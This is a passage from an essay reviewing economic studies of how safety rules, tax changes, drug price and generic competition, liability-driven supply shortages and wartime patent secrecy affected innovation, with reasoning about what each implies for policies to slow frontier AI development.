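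UCLA responded by greatly expanding safety training and inspections. About 6,000 people took safety classes there in 2008, 13,000 in 2009 and almost 22,000 in 2012. Inspectors made about 1,100 visits to laboratories in 2008 and 4,500 in 2012, some of them unannounced. Across the University of California, laboratories had to write procedures for handling, storing and disposing of hazardous materials, which eventually covered about 1,000 chemicals.

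Many scientists regard such rules as a tax on their work. In a 2013 survey by UCLA and the journal *Nature*, a fifth of respondents said that safety rules had harmed their productivity. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, express the disagreement in a small model. The head of a laboratory divides effort between research, $r$, and safety, $s$, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and does best by choosing

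$$r = 1 - \rho s.$$

The number $\rho$ stands for how much safety work adds to the cost of doing more research. If $\rho$ is 0.5, raising safety effort from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts research effort from 0.9 to 0.8, a fall of 11 per cent. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the same change cuts research effort by 2 per cent. $\rho$ could also be negative, because a safer laboratory has fewer interruptions from accidents and may attract better staff.

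To find out which it was, the researchers collected the publications of 592 chemistry laboratories at the University of California from 2004 to 2017, leaving out the one where Sangji had worked. Chemistry PhD students sorted them into 512 "wet" laboratories, which handle chemicals and biological materials, and 80 "dry" ones, which do theory or computation and were unlikely to be affected much by the new rules. After 2008 the wet laboratories each published an average of 0.28 fewer papers a year than the comparison with dry ones predicted, a drop of about 3 per cent that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. By contrast, earlier researchers estimated that scientists publish about 20 per cent less after the unexpected death of a helpful and productive co-author, and about 15 per cent less after losing their equipment in an accident.

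Some laboratories did cut back on dangerous chemicals after the accident. Among the 42 wet laboratories at UCLA with enough data to rank, the eight that had used dangerous compounds most often before the accident went on to publish 1.17 fewer papers a year mentioning dangerous chemicals, compared with the rest. Flammable substances accounted for most of the fall. These eight laboratories also became much less willing to try dangerous compounds that nobody at UCLA had used before, and their most hazardous papers stayed closer to subjects they already knew. Their total output held up, and a comparison of abstracts found no general change of subject. The reduction in work with flammable chemicals was largest in 2013 and 2014 and was no longer statistically significant after 2015.

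Eight laboratories are a small sample, and the finding on total output also has weaknesses. The professors were reacting to the fear of prosecution as well as to the rules, and the study can't separate their effects. The university also paid for protective equipment and made the paperwork quicker, so the laboratories did not bear the full cost. Growth in grants to wet laboratories could have hidden some damage, although according to the paper, research money was growing faster in computer science than in chemistry. The best estimate is a fall of 3 per cent, so a true fall of that size or somewhat larger remains quite possible.

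Rules of this kind seem to do little to slow a whole field. They did not change the rewards for publishing, and much of the work of complying came at the start, when laboratories wrote their procedures and trained their staff. That may be why output dipped slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recovered, if it dipped at all.

I expect similar rules for AI, such as training courses, inspections and written procedures, would make developers more careful with their riskiest experiments without delaying the next model by much. A compulsory waiting period would cause a more lasting delay, because laboratories get faster at paperwork with practice but can't shorten a 14-day wait.

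### A tax rule that nobody expected

The third policy affected companies and involved far more money. From 1954 an American company could deduct all its research spending from its taxable income in the same year. In 2017 Congress passed a large tax cut and, to make the cost look smaller, added a rule that from 2022 companies would have to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. According to *American innovation got slammed by the "temporary" end of a key tax incentive*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, legislators meant to remove the rule before it took effect. They didn't manage it in time. A manager at one manufacturer told the *Wall Street Journal* that his company had expected Congress to fix the problem, "so we really didn't plan for it".

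Suppose a profitable company spends $100 million on domestic research in one year and pays tax at the federal rate of 21 per cent. The five-year deduction period starts halfway through that year, so the deductions fall in six tax years.

| Year | Deduction under the old rule | Deduction under the new rule | Change in tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $10m | +$18.9m |
| 2 to 5 (each year) | none | $20m | −$4.2m |
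| 6 | none | $10m | −$2.1m |

The company pays $18.9 million more tax in the first year and gets all of it back over the next five. Its lasting loss comes only from the wait. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the tax savings under the new rule are worth, in millions of dollars,

$$2.1+\frac{4.2}{1.05}+\frac{4.2}{1.05^2}+\frac{4.2}{1.05^3}+\frac{4.2}{1.05^4}+\frac{2.1}{1.05^5}\approx 18.6.$$

Under the old rule they were worth $21 million, so the company loses about $2.4 million. Its research used to cost $79 million after tax and now costs $81.4 million, a rise of 3 per cent.

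*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) found a considerable fall in research spending, even though a rise that small should not change many plans. The study compared two groups of companies that faced nearly the same economy but had different year-ends. The rule applied to financial years that began in 2022, so a company whose year ended in December 2022 had to follow it, while one whose year ended that September, October or November could still use the old deduction. The sample contained 1,011 listed companies that did research, and 918 of them had December year-ends.

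The December companies' research spending fell by 4.5 per cent on average, relative to the others. Among the most research-intensive companies it fell by 11.6 per cent, which the paper estimates at $18.0 billion in the first year. The paper found no sign that the comparison companies had hurried their research forward to beat the deadline, which would have produced the same gap.

### Why companies cut so much

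Cowx and colleagues use a discount rate of 8 per cent, at which the rule raises the after-tax cost of research by 4.5 per cent. This implies that the most research-intensive companies cut their research spending by about 2.6 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in cost. They made these cuts within a year, although more than half of research spending goes on the pay of scientists and engineers, whom companies are reluctant to dismiss.

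The most likely explanation is that managers were short of cash and cared more about the first-year tax bill than the lasting cost. Take a company that earns $100 million and spends all of it on research. Under the old rule it had no taxable profit. Under the new one it can deduct only $10 million, so it owes $18.9 million that it doesn't have, unless it can offset the rest with past losses. If it keeps spending $100 million every year, it pays a total of $52.5 million in extra tax over five years and recovers none of it until it reduces its research. For a company that could borrow only at 20 per cent, even the lasting cost would be $7.2 million on each $100 million of research, three times the figure at 5 per cent.

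The pattern of cuts fits this explanation. Companies whose operations were losing cash cut research by 14 per cent, and the small, young companies that one standard index classes as short of finance cut it by 26 per cent. Companies with plenty of cash largely maintained their research and bought back fewer of their own shares instead. I therefore doubt that a similar rule would reduce research much at a company like Anthropic, which has plenty of cash after its share sale.

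The timing fits less well, because the decline in the quarterly figures begins in the first three months of 2022, when many managers still expected Congress to repeal the rule. Some companies had not yet paid anything extra. Leidos, a defence contractor, told investors that it made no payments under the rule during 2022 and settled that year's bill in January 2023. A company that hadn't planned for the rule or paid anything under it had little reason to cut research in early 2022.

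Something else may therefore have contributed. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and investors became much less willing to fund young technology and biotechnology companies, which do a lot of research and have little cash. To account for this, the study compares such companies with similar ones in the other group, but that group contained only 93 companies. Just 12 of the group's yearly observations counted as constrained by one common measure of financial distress, so the researchers had to drop the measure. When they limited the affected group to December companies that had reported the change in their accounts, the estimated fall was the same size but no longer statistically significant. The estimated total has also changed since an earlier version of the paper (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2024), which put the loss among the most research-intensive companies at $12.2 billion.

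I think the rule reduced research spending, and that 11.6 per cent is probably towards the high end of the effect. Nobody knows how much innovation was lost as a result. Companies with more valuable patents cut about as much as others, and the study had no data on which projects each company gave up. If progress fell in proportion to spending, a lasting cut of 4.5 per cent would delay ten years' work by nearly six months, and one of 11.6 per cent by about sixteen months. If companies dropped their weakest projects first, the delay would be shorter. The long-run effect will stay unknown, because Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025 (Levy and Christenson, *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After the OBBBA*, 2025).

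Clancy wrote his review before this study appeared, so he based his low estimate of the effect of research-cost policies only on the stem cell and laboratory cases. In the tax case, companies that had to pay in cash cut back more sharply than the chemists did. This makes me think that the stem cell and laboratory policies were weak, but that research-cost policies in general may not be.

### Research tax credits and relabelled spending

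There is much more evidence on policies that make research cheaper. The United States introduced a tax credit for research in 1981, and many other countries have one. *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?* (Mulligan, Baid and Lakdawalla, 2025) reviews the studies. An early study by Bronwyn Hall examined the American credit, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997, and Irem Guceri studied medium-sized British companies that became eligible for a more generous scheme. Dividing the response in each study by the change in cost makes the results comparable with those for the 2022 rule.

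| Study | Change in the cost of research | Change in research spending | Response to each 1% change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, United States | −5% | +8% to +13% after two years | 1.6% to 2.6% |
| Bloom and colleagues, first response | −10% | +1% | 0.1% |
| Bloom and colleagues, long run | −10% | almost +10% | about 1% |
| Guceri, Britain | −10% | +8.8% to +11.8% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| Cowx and colleagues, all companies | +4.5% | −4.5% in the first year | 1% |
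| Cowx and colleagues, most research-intensive | +4.5% | −11.6% in the first year | 2.6% |

Most long-run estimates are near 1, so the average response to the 2022 rule is typical in size, though it came quickly. The response of the research-intensive companies equals the highest estimate in the older studies.

These figures all describe what companies reported as research, and a tax credit gives them a reason to report more. A company can reclassify an engineer who keeps a production line running as a researcher without changing her work. Guceri warns that such relabelling can account for almost all of an apparent increase. Another review found that credits raised reported research more in low-technology industries than in high-technology ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the credits mostly paid for new inventions. Mulligan and colleagues conclude that credits reliably raise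 spending but have mixed effects on innovation.

The best evidence on the other side is also British. When small and medium-sized companies became eligible for more generous tax relief, they spent more on research and obtained more patents, and both increases lasted. Other companies that worked with similar technology also obtained more patents, even though they received no relief. Relabelling other spending as research can't explain the extra patents in either group.

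Raising the cost of research reverses the incentive, so companies gain by calling research something else. Rebecca Lester, who co-wrote the tax study, suggested in the SIEPR article that companies wanting to keep investing might consider reclassifying expenses. If many did, part of the measured fall happened only in the accounts. The study used companies' published accounts rather than their tax returns, which probably limits the problem, since the two can define research differently. In a later policy brief, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Lester and her co-authors add that companies also reduced the number of employees working on research. That makes it less likely that the fall was only relabelling, although companies can relabel jobs just as easily.

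A government that taxed AI research would face this problem immediately. The 2022 rule counted software development as research, so a company gained little by calling its AI researchers software engineers. To tax AI research alone, a government would have to separate it from other software work, often done by the same team on the same computers, and would get most of the information for doing so from the companies themselves.

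## Making innovation less profitable: drug revenues, generic competition and fuel prices

A government that taxed AI research would have to distinguish it from other software work. It could avoid that problem by reducing the profits from finished products instead, since sales are easier to observe than research. The best evidence on such policies comes from medicines. Drug companies spend heavily on research for years before they sell anything, and governments strongly influence what they can charge.

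### Why research follows expected profit

Suppose a company must spend $40 million to find a promising compound and another $100 million to test it. The company expects the drug to earn $200 million, after allowing for the chance of failure, so the project is worth starting. If a new law reduces the expected earnings to $130 million, the company will not start the project, because the total cost is $140 million. But a company that has already found its compound will carry on, because it can't get the $40 million back and can still spend $100 million to earn $130 million.

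A cut in profits reduces new projects first. In Darren Filson's 2012 model of the drug industry, most drugs already in development remain worth finishing unless the cut is extreme. New drugs can therefore keep arriving for years after companies begin starting fewer projects.

Companies can also respond before a policy affects their revenue. In 2003 Congress passed a law adding prescription drugs to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and the coverage began in 2006. Filson and colleagues found that in 2004 and 2005, before coverage began, the number of drugs entering Phase 1 trials was 26 per cent above its earlier trend, and that from 2008 to 2010 it was 51 per cent above.

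Current profits matter too. As with the 2022 tax rule, a company short of cash may cut research even if its long-term prospects are unchanged. Most policies change current and expected profits together, so researchers often can't tell which caused a response.

### How much drug research depends on revenue

Filson and colleagues base their elasticity range of 0.25 to 1.5 on six studies. Three used real changes in drug markets. Acemoglu and Linn followed 33 categories of drug as the American population aged and its income changed. Blume-Kohout and Sood studied the new Medicare coverage, which mattered far more for Alzheimer's drugs than for contraceptives. Dubois and colleagues estimated the worldwide revenue companies could expect from treating different diseases.

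The other three used computer models of companies' decisions. They are by Filson, by Abbott and Vernon, and by Adams at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the effects of legislation.

| Study | Source of the change in revenue | Elasticity for US revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Changes in the US population | 1 to 1.5 |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | New Medicare drug coverage | 2.8 in the first years |
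| Dubois and colleagues | Changes in worldwide market size | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Abbott and Vernon | Simulated price cuts of 10% to 25% | 0.6 |
| Abbott and Vernon | Simulated price cuts of 40% to 50% | 1.4 |
| Filson | Simulated 10% rise in the number of patients | about 1 in the long run |
| Adams (CBO) | Simulated cut in profits from top drugs | at least 0.45 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Acemoglu and Linn originally reported an elasticity of 4 to 6 with respect to the "potential" market, which they calculated from the population's age and income. When the potential market grew by 1 per cent, actual sales grew by about 4 per cent, so the response to actual sales is about a quarter as large.

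The Medicare estimate is high partly because it covers only the first wave of new projects, before competition from those projects discourages later ones. In Filson's model, if every country abandoned price controls, the number of research programmes would almost triple at first and then settle at about 50 per cent above its old level.

Dubois and colleagues' estimate of 0.23 is low partly because it covers worldwide revenue. The United States accounts for about 40 per cent of that revenue but 64 to 78 per cent of the profit. If foreign revenue had no effect on research, the whole response would come from the American 40 per cent, and the elasticity for US revenue would be 0.23 divided by 0.4, or about 0.58.

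The CBO model simulates a policy that reduces the industry's expected profits by 18 per cent. It predicts little immediate change in the number of new drugs, but 8 per cent fewer a year by the third decade. Filson and colleagues think this reduction is too small because the model assumes that companies would look for as many new compounds as before. The simulated policy also affects only drugs that a company already expects to be among the most profitable fifth. A real price law applies to whichever drugs turn out to sell well, so it lowers the expected value of every project that might produce one. Filson is defending his own higher estimate, but both criticisms are reasonable.

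At these elasticities, a lasting 20 per cent cut in US revenue would reduce drug innovation by 5 to 30 per cent. Ten years of work would take about six months longer at the low end and more than four years longer at the high end. We can be fairly confident that a large revenue cut slows drug development, but not that the effect is large enough to matter.

### Competition from generic drugs

When a company loses its patent on a drug, other manufacturers can sell cheap copies, known as generics. In the working paper *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014, revised 2022), Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins studied how this competition affected research in the United States from 1998 to 2010. For each company and type of treatment, they counted the new compounds that entered animal testing or Phase 1 trials each year. They compared this number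 with generics' share of the combined sales of generics and the company's own branded drugs.

A 10 per cent increase in that share, say from 60 to 66 per cent, was associated with about 6.7 per cent fewer new compounds from the company in that market the following year. Compounds that were the first of their kind fell by almost as much, 6 per cent, so companies were giving up more than minor variations on existing drugs.

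The cause could run the other way. If a company's research keeps failing, it launches no new drugs while its old patents expire, so its generic share rises. To address this, the researchers used legal challenges to patents that had not yet expired. These challenges rose from one in 1994 to 230 in 2010, largely because of court decisions and regulatory changes that had little to do with any one company's research. This method gave an estimated fall of 12.5 to 13.9 per cent, compared with 3 to 4 per cent from other methods. The direction of the effect therefore seems well established, but its size is uncertain.

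These figures are for single companies, and market totals may differ. When the researchers added up all the companies in each market, a 10 per cent increase in generic competition went with a fall of only about 1.1 per cent in the total, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Branstetter and colleagues prefer the company figures because market totals hide large differences between companies (those with strong records in a market cut back less). But a slowdown depends on the total, which seems to have fallen by much less than the company figure of 6.7 per cent.

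The total number of compounds in early development rose during the period, as companies moved to diseases with fewer generic treatments. They also moved from conventional chemical drugs to biologics, which are large molecules such as proteins. Until 2010, American law had no special route for approving copies of biologics, and the first such copy did not reach the market until 2015. A company could therefore stay in the same disease area and avoid generic competition by changing the kind of drug it developed.

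Clancy rightly counts this study as evidence that cutting profits reduces research, but part of the effect may have another cause. A market full of generics usually has good treatments already, so a new drug has to be much better to be worth developing. The researchers could not separate this effect from that of lower prices. They also accept that moving research to neglected diseases may benefit patients.

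### Vaccines and the reward for success

Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examined three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the government recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare began to cover flu vaccination in full. The government wanted more people to get existing vaccines, and any effect on research was incidental.

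She compared the six affected diseases with 26 others for which companies were also testing vaccines. In the mid-1980s companies started about one trial every two years for each affected disease. The policies added a further 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year. The increase came after about a year, roughly the time a company needs to organise a trial, and lasted until the data ended in 1999. There were no additional approvals in the first six years of a policy, but after seven years or more there were 0.3 to 0.4 more a year for each disease.

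The delay also matters when judging a policy that cuts profits. If regulators had counted approved vaccines after five years, they would have concluded that the extra profit had no effect, even though companies had been running more trials for four years.

Finkelstein found no clear effect on animal testing or patents, and Clancy says that market rewards have only a weak effect on fundamental science. If that is right, a profit cut would leave much basic research intact, ready for companies to use if profits recovered. But Finkelstein's data on animal tests were poor, and the margin of error covers anything from a moderate fall to an increase about as large as the average number of tests. Branstetter and colleagues did find an effect when they counted animal tests together with Phase 1 trials.

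Cuts and increases in profits also affect research differently. A deep enough price cut can stop research altogether, while a price rise of the same size has a weaker effect. Companies also keep what they learned before a cut. If they lose interest in a vaccine after years of trials, the results remain available to whoever takes it up next.

### The Inflation Reduction Act as a live test

In August 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act gave the US government the power to negotiate what Medicare pays for some drugs. Chemical drugs become eligible nine years after approval and biologics after 13, if their Medicare sales exceed $200 million a year. The Act also makes companies pay a rebate if they raise prices faster than inflation. The first negotiated prices took effect in 2026.

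The industry group PhRMA told a court in 2023 that the law would slow innovation drastically. The University of Chicago economist Tomas Philipson says it is already damaging cancer research. His argument is quoted in *Biden's Drug Price Controls Are Slowing the Race for the Cure*, from the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, a campaign group where he is a senior fellow. Of the 184 cancer therapies first approved between 2000 and 2024, about 42 per cent later won approval for further uses, such as treating another type of cancer.

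The law could discourage this follow-on research because the nine or 13 years start with the drug's first approval. If a company takes six years to show that a chemical drug works against a second cancer, it has only three years to sell the drug for that use before negotiation becomes possible. This gives companies a reason to do less follow-on research, but the 42 per cent describes what they did over a quarter of a century, mostly before the law existed. It indicates how much research might be at risk, but we can't use it to tell whether companies have cut any.

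*Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions*, a Brookings Institution paper by Frank and Graham (2025), examines whether the law reduced research spending. Almost every large drug company sells to Medicare, so Frank and Graham had no unaffected group for comparison. They instead compared companies by the share of their 2019 revenue that came from Medicare, which averaged 22.6 per cent. If the law discouraged research, companies with a higher share should have cut research spending more after August 2022.

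By the end of 2024, research spending as a share of revenue had risen slightly more at the companies that depended more on Medicare, though the difference was not statistically significant. This ratio can be misleading because it also rises when revenue falls and research spending stays the same. But Frank and Graham found a similar result for research spending itself. Each additional percentage point of revenue from Medicare was associated with about 0.7 per cent more research spending after the law passed, and that difference was statistically significant.

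These results are strong evidence that research at large companies did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the law did no harm. The sample contains no small companies that depend on investors and have yet to sell a drug. If the law reduced research equally at every company, a comparison between companies would not detect it. Companies could also have dropped follow-on cancer trials and started other work without cutting total spending, so Philipson could be right, and so could Frank and Graham.

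The Act may also have reduced expected revenue only slightly. It limits what Medicare patients pay for their drugs to $2,000 a year and makes several vaccines free to them, which should increase sales. Negotiation applies only late in a drug's life, and every drug in the first two rounds had annual sales of at least $1 billion. Frank and Graham suggest that companies might even do more research, because they can still price new drugs freely, while older drugs become subject to negotiation.

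A rough calculation shows that the effect would be hard to detect in 28 months of accounts from a small group of very different companies. Suppose the law reduced a typical company's expected Medicare revenue by 10 per cent. If Medicare provides 22.6 per cent of its revenue, the company would lose about 2.3 per cent overall. At elasticities of 0.25 to 1.5, its innovation would fall by 0.6 to 3.4 per cent.

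Under the CBO model, too, the number of new drugs would not have fallen visibly by now, because most of the effect appears decades later. Frank and Graham point out that many of the more alarming forecasts come from studies of much deeper price cuts than those in the Act. While PhRMA was warning the court, an AstraZeneca executive told investors in 2024 that the law's effect would be "manageable", and Sanofi's chief executive saw no meaningful impact on the company's products. Both companies announced large increases in research spending at about the same time. An industry has reason to exaggerate the harm when suing the government and to play it down when talking to shareholders, so research budgets are a better guide than either statement.

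The experience with the Act so far shows that a government can target some of the industry's best-selling products without an obvious fall in research, but it is not evidence of what would happen if a government deliberately made research much less profitable.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Carbon taxes are the best-known attempt to make an unwanted technology less profitable. Few countries have introduced substantial ones, so economists often study changes in fuel prices instead. When fuel prices rise, buyers have less reason to choose cars that use a lot of fuel, so carmakers can expect to earn less from improving those cars.

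Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, collected car industry patents from 80 countries over several decades. They classed patents on internal combustion engines as "dirty" and patents on technologies such as electric and hybrid cars as "clean". When companies faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, their patenting shifted towards clean technologies.

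In the accepted version of the paper, Aghion and his co-authors describe the change as relatively more innovation in clean technologies. They go further in the published abstract, saying that companies also innovate less in dirty ones. The difference matters for a slowdown because a relative shift towards clean technologies can happen without any fall in dirty research. Suppose a carmaker files 100 combustion patents and 20 electric ones a year. If higher fuel prices change these to 100 and 30, the company has shifted towards electric cars but its combustion research hasn't slowed. If they change to 90 and 30, combustion research has slowed by 10 per cent and total patenting is the same as before.

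Clancy also reports that in some studies he reviewed, higher fuel prices go with less patenting of combustion engine technology, so part of the change does seem to be a real slowdown. But expensive fuel also gives companies a reason to make combustion engines more efficient, which makes its effect more complicated than that of an ordinary profit cut. A carmaker may spend less on powerful engines and more on economical ones, and both kinds of work can appear in the combustion patents.

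The study also found that companies tend to continue with the kind of technology they already know, a pattern called path dependence, and that other companies' inventions influence them. A carmaker with a long record in combustion engines is likely to keep patenting them even when fuel is expensive. But once it has hired battery engineers and accumulated electric patents, it is likely to keep developing electric technology for the same reason. The effect of a fuel tax could therefore grow over time, whereas the effect of the stem cell restrictions faded within about three years.

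For climate policy, moving engineers from petrol engines to batteries is a success even if the industry invents just as much in total. Drug companies similarly slowed the development of chemical drugs by moving to biologics. Both industries could switch to a related technology with better prospects, so neither case shows that a profit cut would slow a whole industry without such an alternative.

### What would carry over to AI

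A government could tax the revenue from frontier AI models or limit what developers charge for them. The drug evidence suggests that such a policy would slow research partly by reducing current profit and partly by reducing expected profit. Expected profit probably matters more for AI companies. Anthropic, for example, could spend the money from its share sale on research even if a new tax took much of its revenue.

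Investors, however, value a company by what they expect it to earn. If they believed that a law would lower those earnings for good, the company's shares would fall at once and its next round of finance would cost more, before the government had collected anything. The response could be faster than in medicine, but it depends on investors believing that the law will last. An investor who expects Congress to repeal a tax within three years has little reason to sell. Finkelstein observes that it can also make sense for a company to ignore the current rules when development takes a long time and policy may change.

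Like a drug company with a half-tested drug, an AI developer that has already paid for its chips and buildings has reason to keep training models as long as they earn more than the remaining costs, such as electricity and staff. A cut in profits would therefore do more to prevent new data centres than to idle existing ones. But a fall in new investment should affect finished products sooner in AI, because a model takes months to develop and a drug can take a decade or so.

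The size of the effect is much harder to predict. In Filson's drug model, if only a few companies have the specialised knowledge to compete, they earn large profits, and a modest price cut may not change their research at all. Frontier AI also has few competitors, and some investors expect an enormous prize. If an investor sees a one-in-ten chance of a developer earning $2 trillion from a project that costs $100 billion and can't be done on a smaller scale, the expected earnings are $200 billion. A government could take a fifth of the earnings and still leave $160 billion, so the project would go ahead. If the investor put the chance at one in 18, the expected earnings would be about $111 billion before the tax and $89 billion after it, and the same policy would stop the project. Outsiders don't know which of these estimates is closer to what investors believe, and they can't find out from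 drug elasticities.

AI developers could also switch products more easily than drug companies can. A drug company that switches from chemical drugs to biologics has to develop a different molecule, but an AI developer can sell the same model to programmers, lawyers and hospitals. If a government reduced the profit from one of these uses, the developer could concentrate on the others without changing its research. A sales tax would also not apply to models that a company keeps for its own researchers, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this use is now speeding up development.

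A policy aimed at slowing general AI would therefore have to reduce the profit from highly capable models in all their uses. It would also help if developers had another product worth building, as carmakers had electric cars. Specialised systems that design proteins or forecast the weather might be that product, if the government could distinguish them from general models and left them untaxed. Path dependence would hinder the switch at first, because the leading developers have built their teams and data centres around general models.

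## Cutting off inputs and forbidding sale: medical implants and wartime secrecy

Taxes and price limits reduce what a company earns from a product, but the company can still make and sell it. Two episodes in the United States left companies with inventions they could not make or could not sell, though neither was meant to slow research. In the early 1990s, American makers of medical implants lost access to materials they could hardly do without. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered thousands of inventors not to sell their inventions to the public or even describe them.

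### From failed jaw implants to a shortage of materials

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Regulators approved its implant in 1983 and surgeons adopted it quickly, but several years later they began to find implants that had broken up and damaged the bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the polymer in the implants.

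Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and that the company's total revenue from the business was a few thousand dollars. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants, and Dow Corning, a leading maker of the implants, went bankrupt in 1995.

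For decades, chemical companies had sold materials for implants on the understanding that the device maker was responsible for testing. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont told its customers that it would phase out such sales within about a year. About 60 per cent of the suppliers in an industry survey said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others would sell only to buyers who agreed to cover any legal costs and could prove they had the insurance or assets to do so.

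The suppliers withdrew even though they were winning in court. In a draft *Statement of the President* (1998), the White House noted that no court had ever found them liable, but that they expected defending themselves to cost far more than they made in profit.

### How much implant innovation fell

Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They used the Patent Office's narrow subclasses of inventions, and counted one as an implant subclass if at least 80 per cent of its patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants might themselves have discouraged research.

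Before 1990 the two groups followed similar paths. From 1990, each implant subclass averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 the comparison predicted, a fall of 36 per cent. The gap grew to about 0.9 patents a year by 1995 as more suppliers withdrew. Clancy, reviewing the 2022 journal version, reports a fall of about 0.3 to 0.5 patents a year.

Companies also sought approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for fewer high-risk implants. Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate is a fall of 50 per cent, though they can't rule out a fall of only 36 per cent, the same as for patents.

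There is good evidence that the shortage of materials caused much of the fall in patenting. One alternative explanation is that patients became afraid of implants, but hospital records show no significant drop in implant operations. Another is that device makers were afraid of being sued themselves. Foreign device makers faced the same liability law when they sold in the United States, yet they reduced their patenting much less than American ones, and they could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad.

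Companies seem to have moved few of their engineers from implants to other devices. When Galasso and Luo excluded companies that patented both kinds of device, the fall was 0.46 patents a year instead of 0.56, so such moves explain at most about 17 per cent of the fall. Implant makers seem to have had no alternative like the biologics that drug companies could turn to when they faced generic competition, so total invention in medical devices probably fell.

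### Why a few suppliers could slow a whole field

Galasso and Luo explain the suppliers' decision with a simple model. A supplier sells the same material to implant makers and to many other industries. At a price $p$ between 0 and 1, a share $1-p$ of potential implant makers find it worth buying. Each sale to an implant maker also exposes the supplier to an expected legal cost $l$, so its profit from implants is

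$$(p-l)(1-p).$$

The most profitable price is $(1+l)/2$, and at that price a share $(1-l)/2$ of the implant makers buy. With no legal risk, half of them buy. If $l$ is 0.5, the price rises and only a quarter buy. Once $l$ reaches 1, no price that an implant maker would pay covers the risk, so the supplier refuses to sell.

Suppliers lost almost no revenue by refusing to sell polymers for implants, which brought in about 0.005 per cent as much as the polymers' other markets. They also couldn't easily tell a safe device from a dangerous one, and many therefore refused to sell polymers for any permanent implant. Their own polymer research did not slow down, even at DuPont.

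The device makers had far more at stake. An industry representative told a Senate hearing in 1994 that there was often no other supplier. Where another existed, finding and testing a replacement material was very expensive. Some companies stockpiled the old materials, and witnesses said that securing supplies was taking money away from new products.

A few companies can therefore slow a whole field if it depends on them and they hardly depend on it. (Makers of AI chips are in a different position, since AI developers are among their largest customers.)

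Clancy counts this case as a policy that reduced profits, but the shortage also made research more expensive. The case is therefore weak support for his conclusion that cutting profits works better than raising research costs.

### Recovery after the 1998 Act

In August 1998 Congress passed the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act* to restore the supply of implant materials. It protects suppliers of raw materials and components from lawsuits over implants, unless they helped design, test or make the device, or their material was defective. The law does not cover the silicone gel and envelope of gel-filled breast implants (Walter and Richards 1999, *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*).

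Suppliers were slow to return. A year later, the trade publication Clinica reported only a modest improvement (*New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers*). But four or five years after the Act, implant patenting by American companies had returned to its old level relative to patenting of other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because device makers had also found other suppliers and offered them better legal protection.

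Patenting did not rise above its old level to make up for the shortfall, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the research was lost rather than postponed. If the shortfall stayed at 36 per cent for the eight years from 1990 to 1998, it added up to almost three years' worth of expected patents.

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress gave the Patent Office the power to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. Examiners sent defence-related applications to a special office, where staff from four government agencies reviewed them. If any one agency recommended secrecy, the Patent Office stopped processing the application and told the inventor not to disclose the invention. From 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The inventor could not appeal, but could offer the invention to the government and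 seek payment if a patent was eventually granted.

The Patent Office issued about 11,200 of these orders, one for every 25 applications, according to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022). But in the peak years, it ordered secrecy for more than 60 per cent of the applications in radar and in synthetic rubber and resins. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of that year, mostly on nuclear energy.

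### How Gross checked that the orders worked

To find out whether the orders kept inventions off the market, Gross used the product catalogues of DuPont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders. He collected 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained about 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents and almost none from secret ones. By the 1949 edition, the difference was no longer significant. Customers couldn't buy the missing products, which might have been DuPont's own or ones it would have bought from other inventors.

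Gross then checked whether information about the secret inventions had leaked. He took 1,143 new words from patent titles across every field and counted how often they appeared each year in the text of other patents and in Google's scanned books. Until 1945, use of the words from secret patents (his examples are "radar" and "penicillin") grew no faster than use of the others. Their use then jumped and stayed higher.

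The jump in books does not occur for words from patents that officials considered for secrecy but did not restrict. This makes it less likely that the jump came from authors' growing interest in military technology after the war. But the government had other security rules, and the word counts can't separate their effect from that of the secrecy orders.

### What secrecy did to later research

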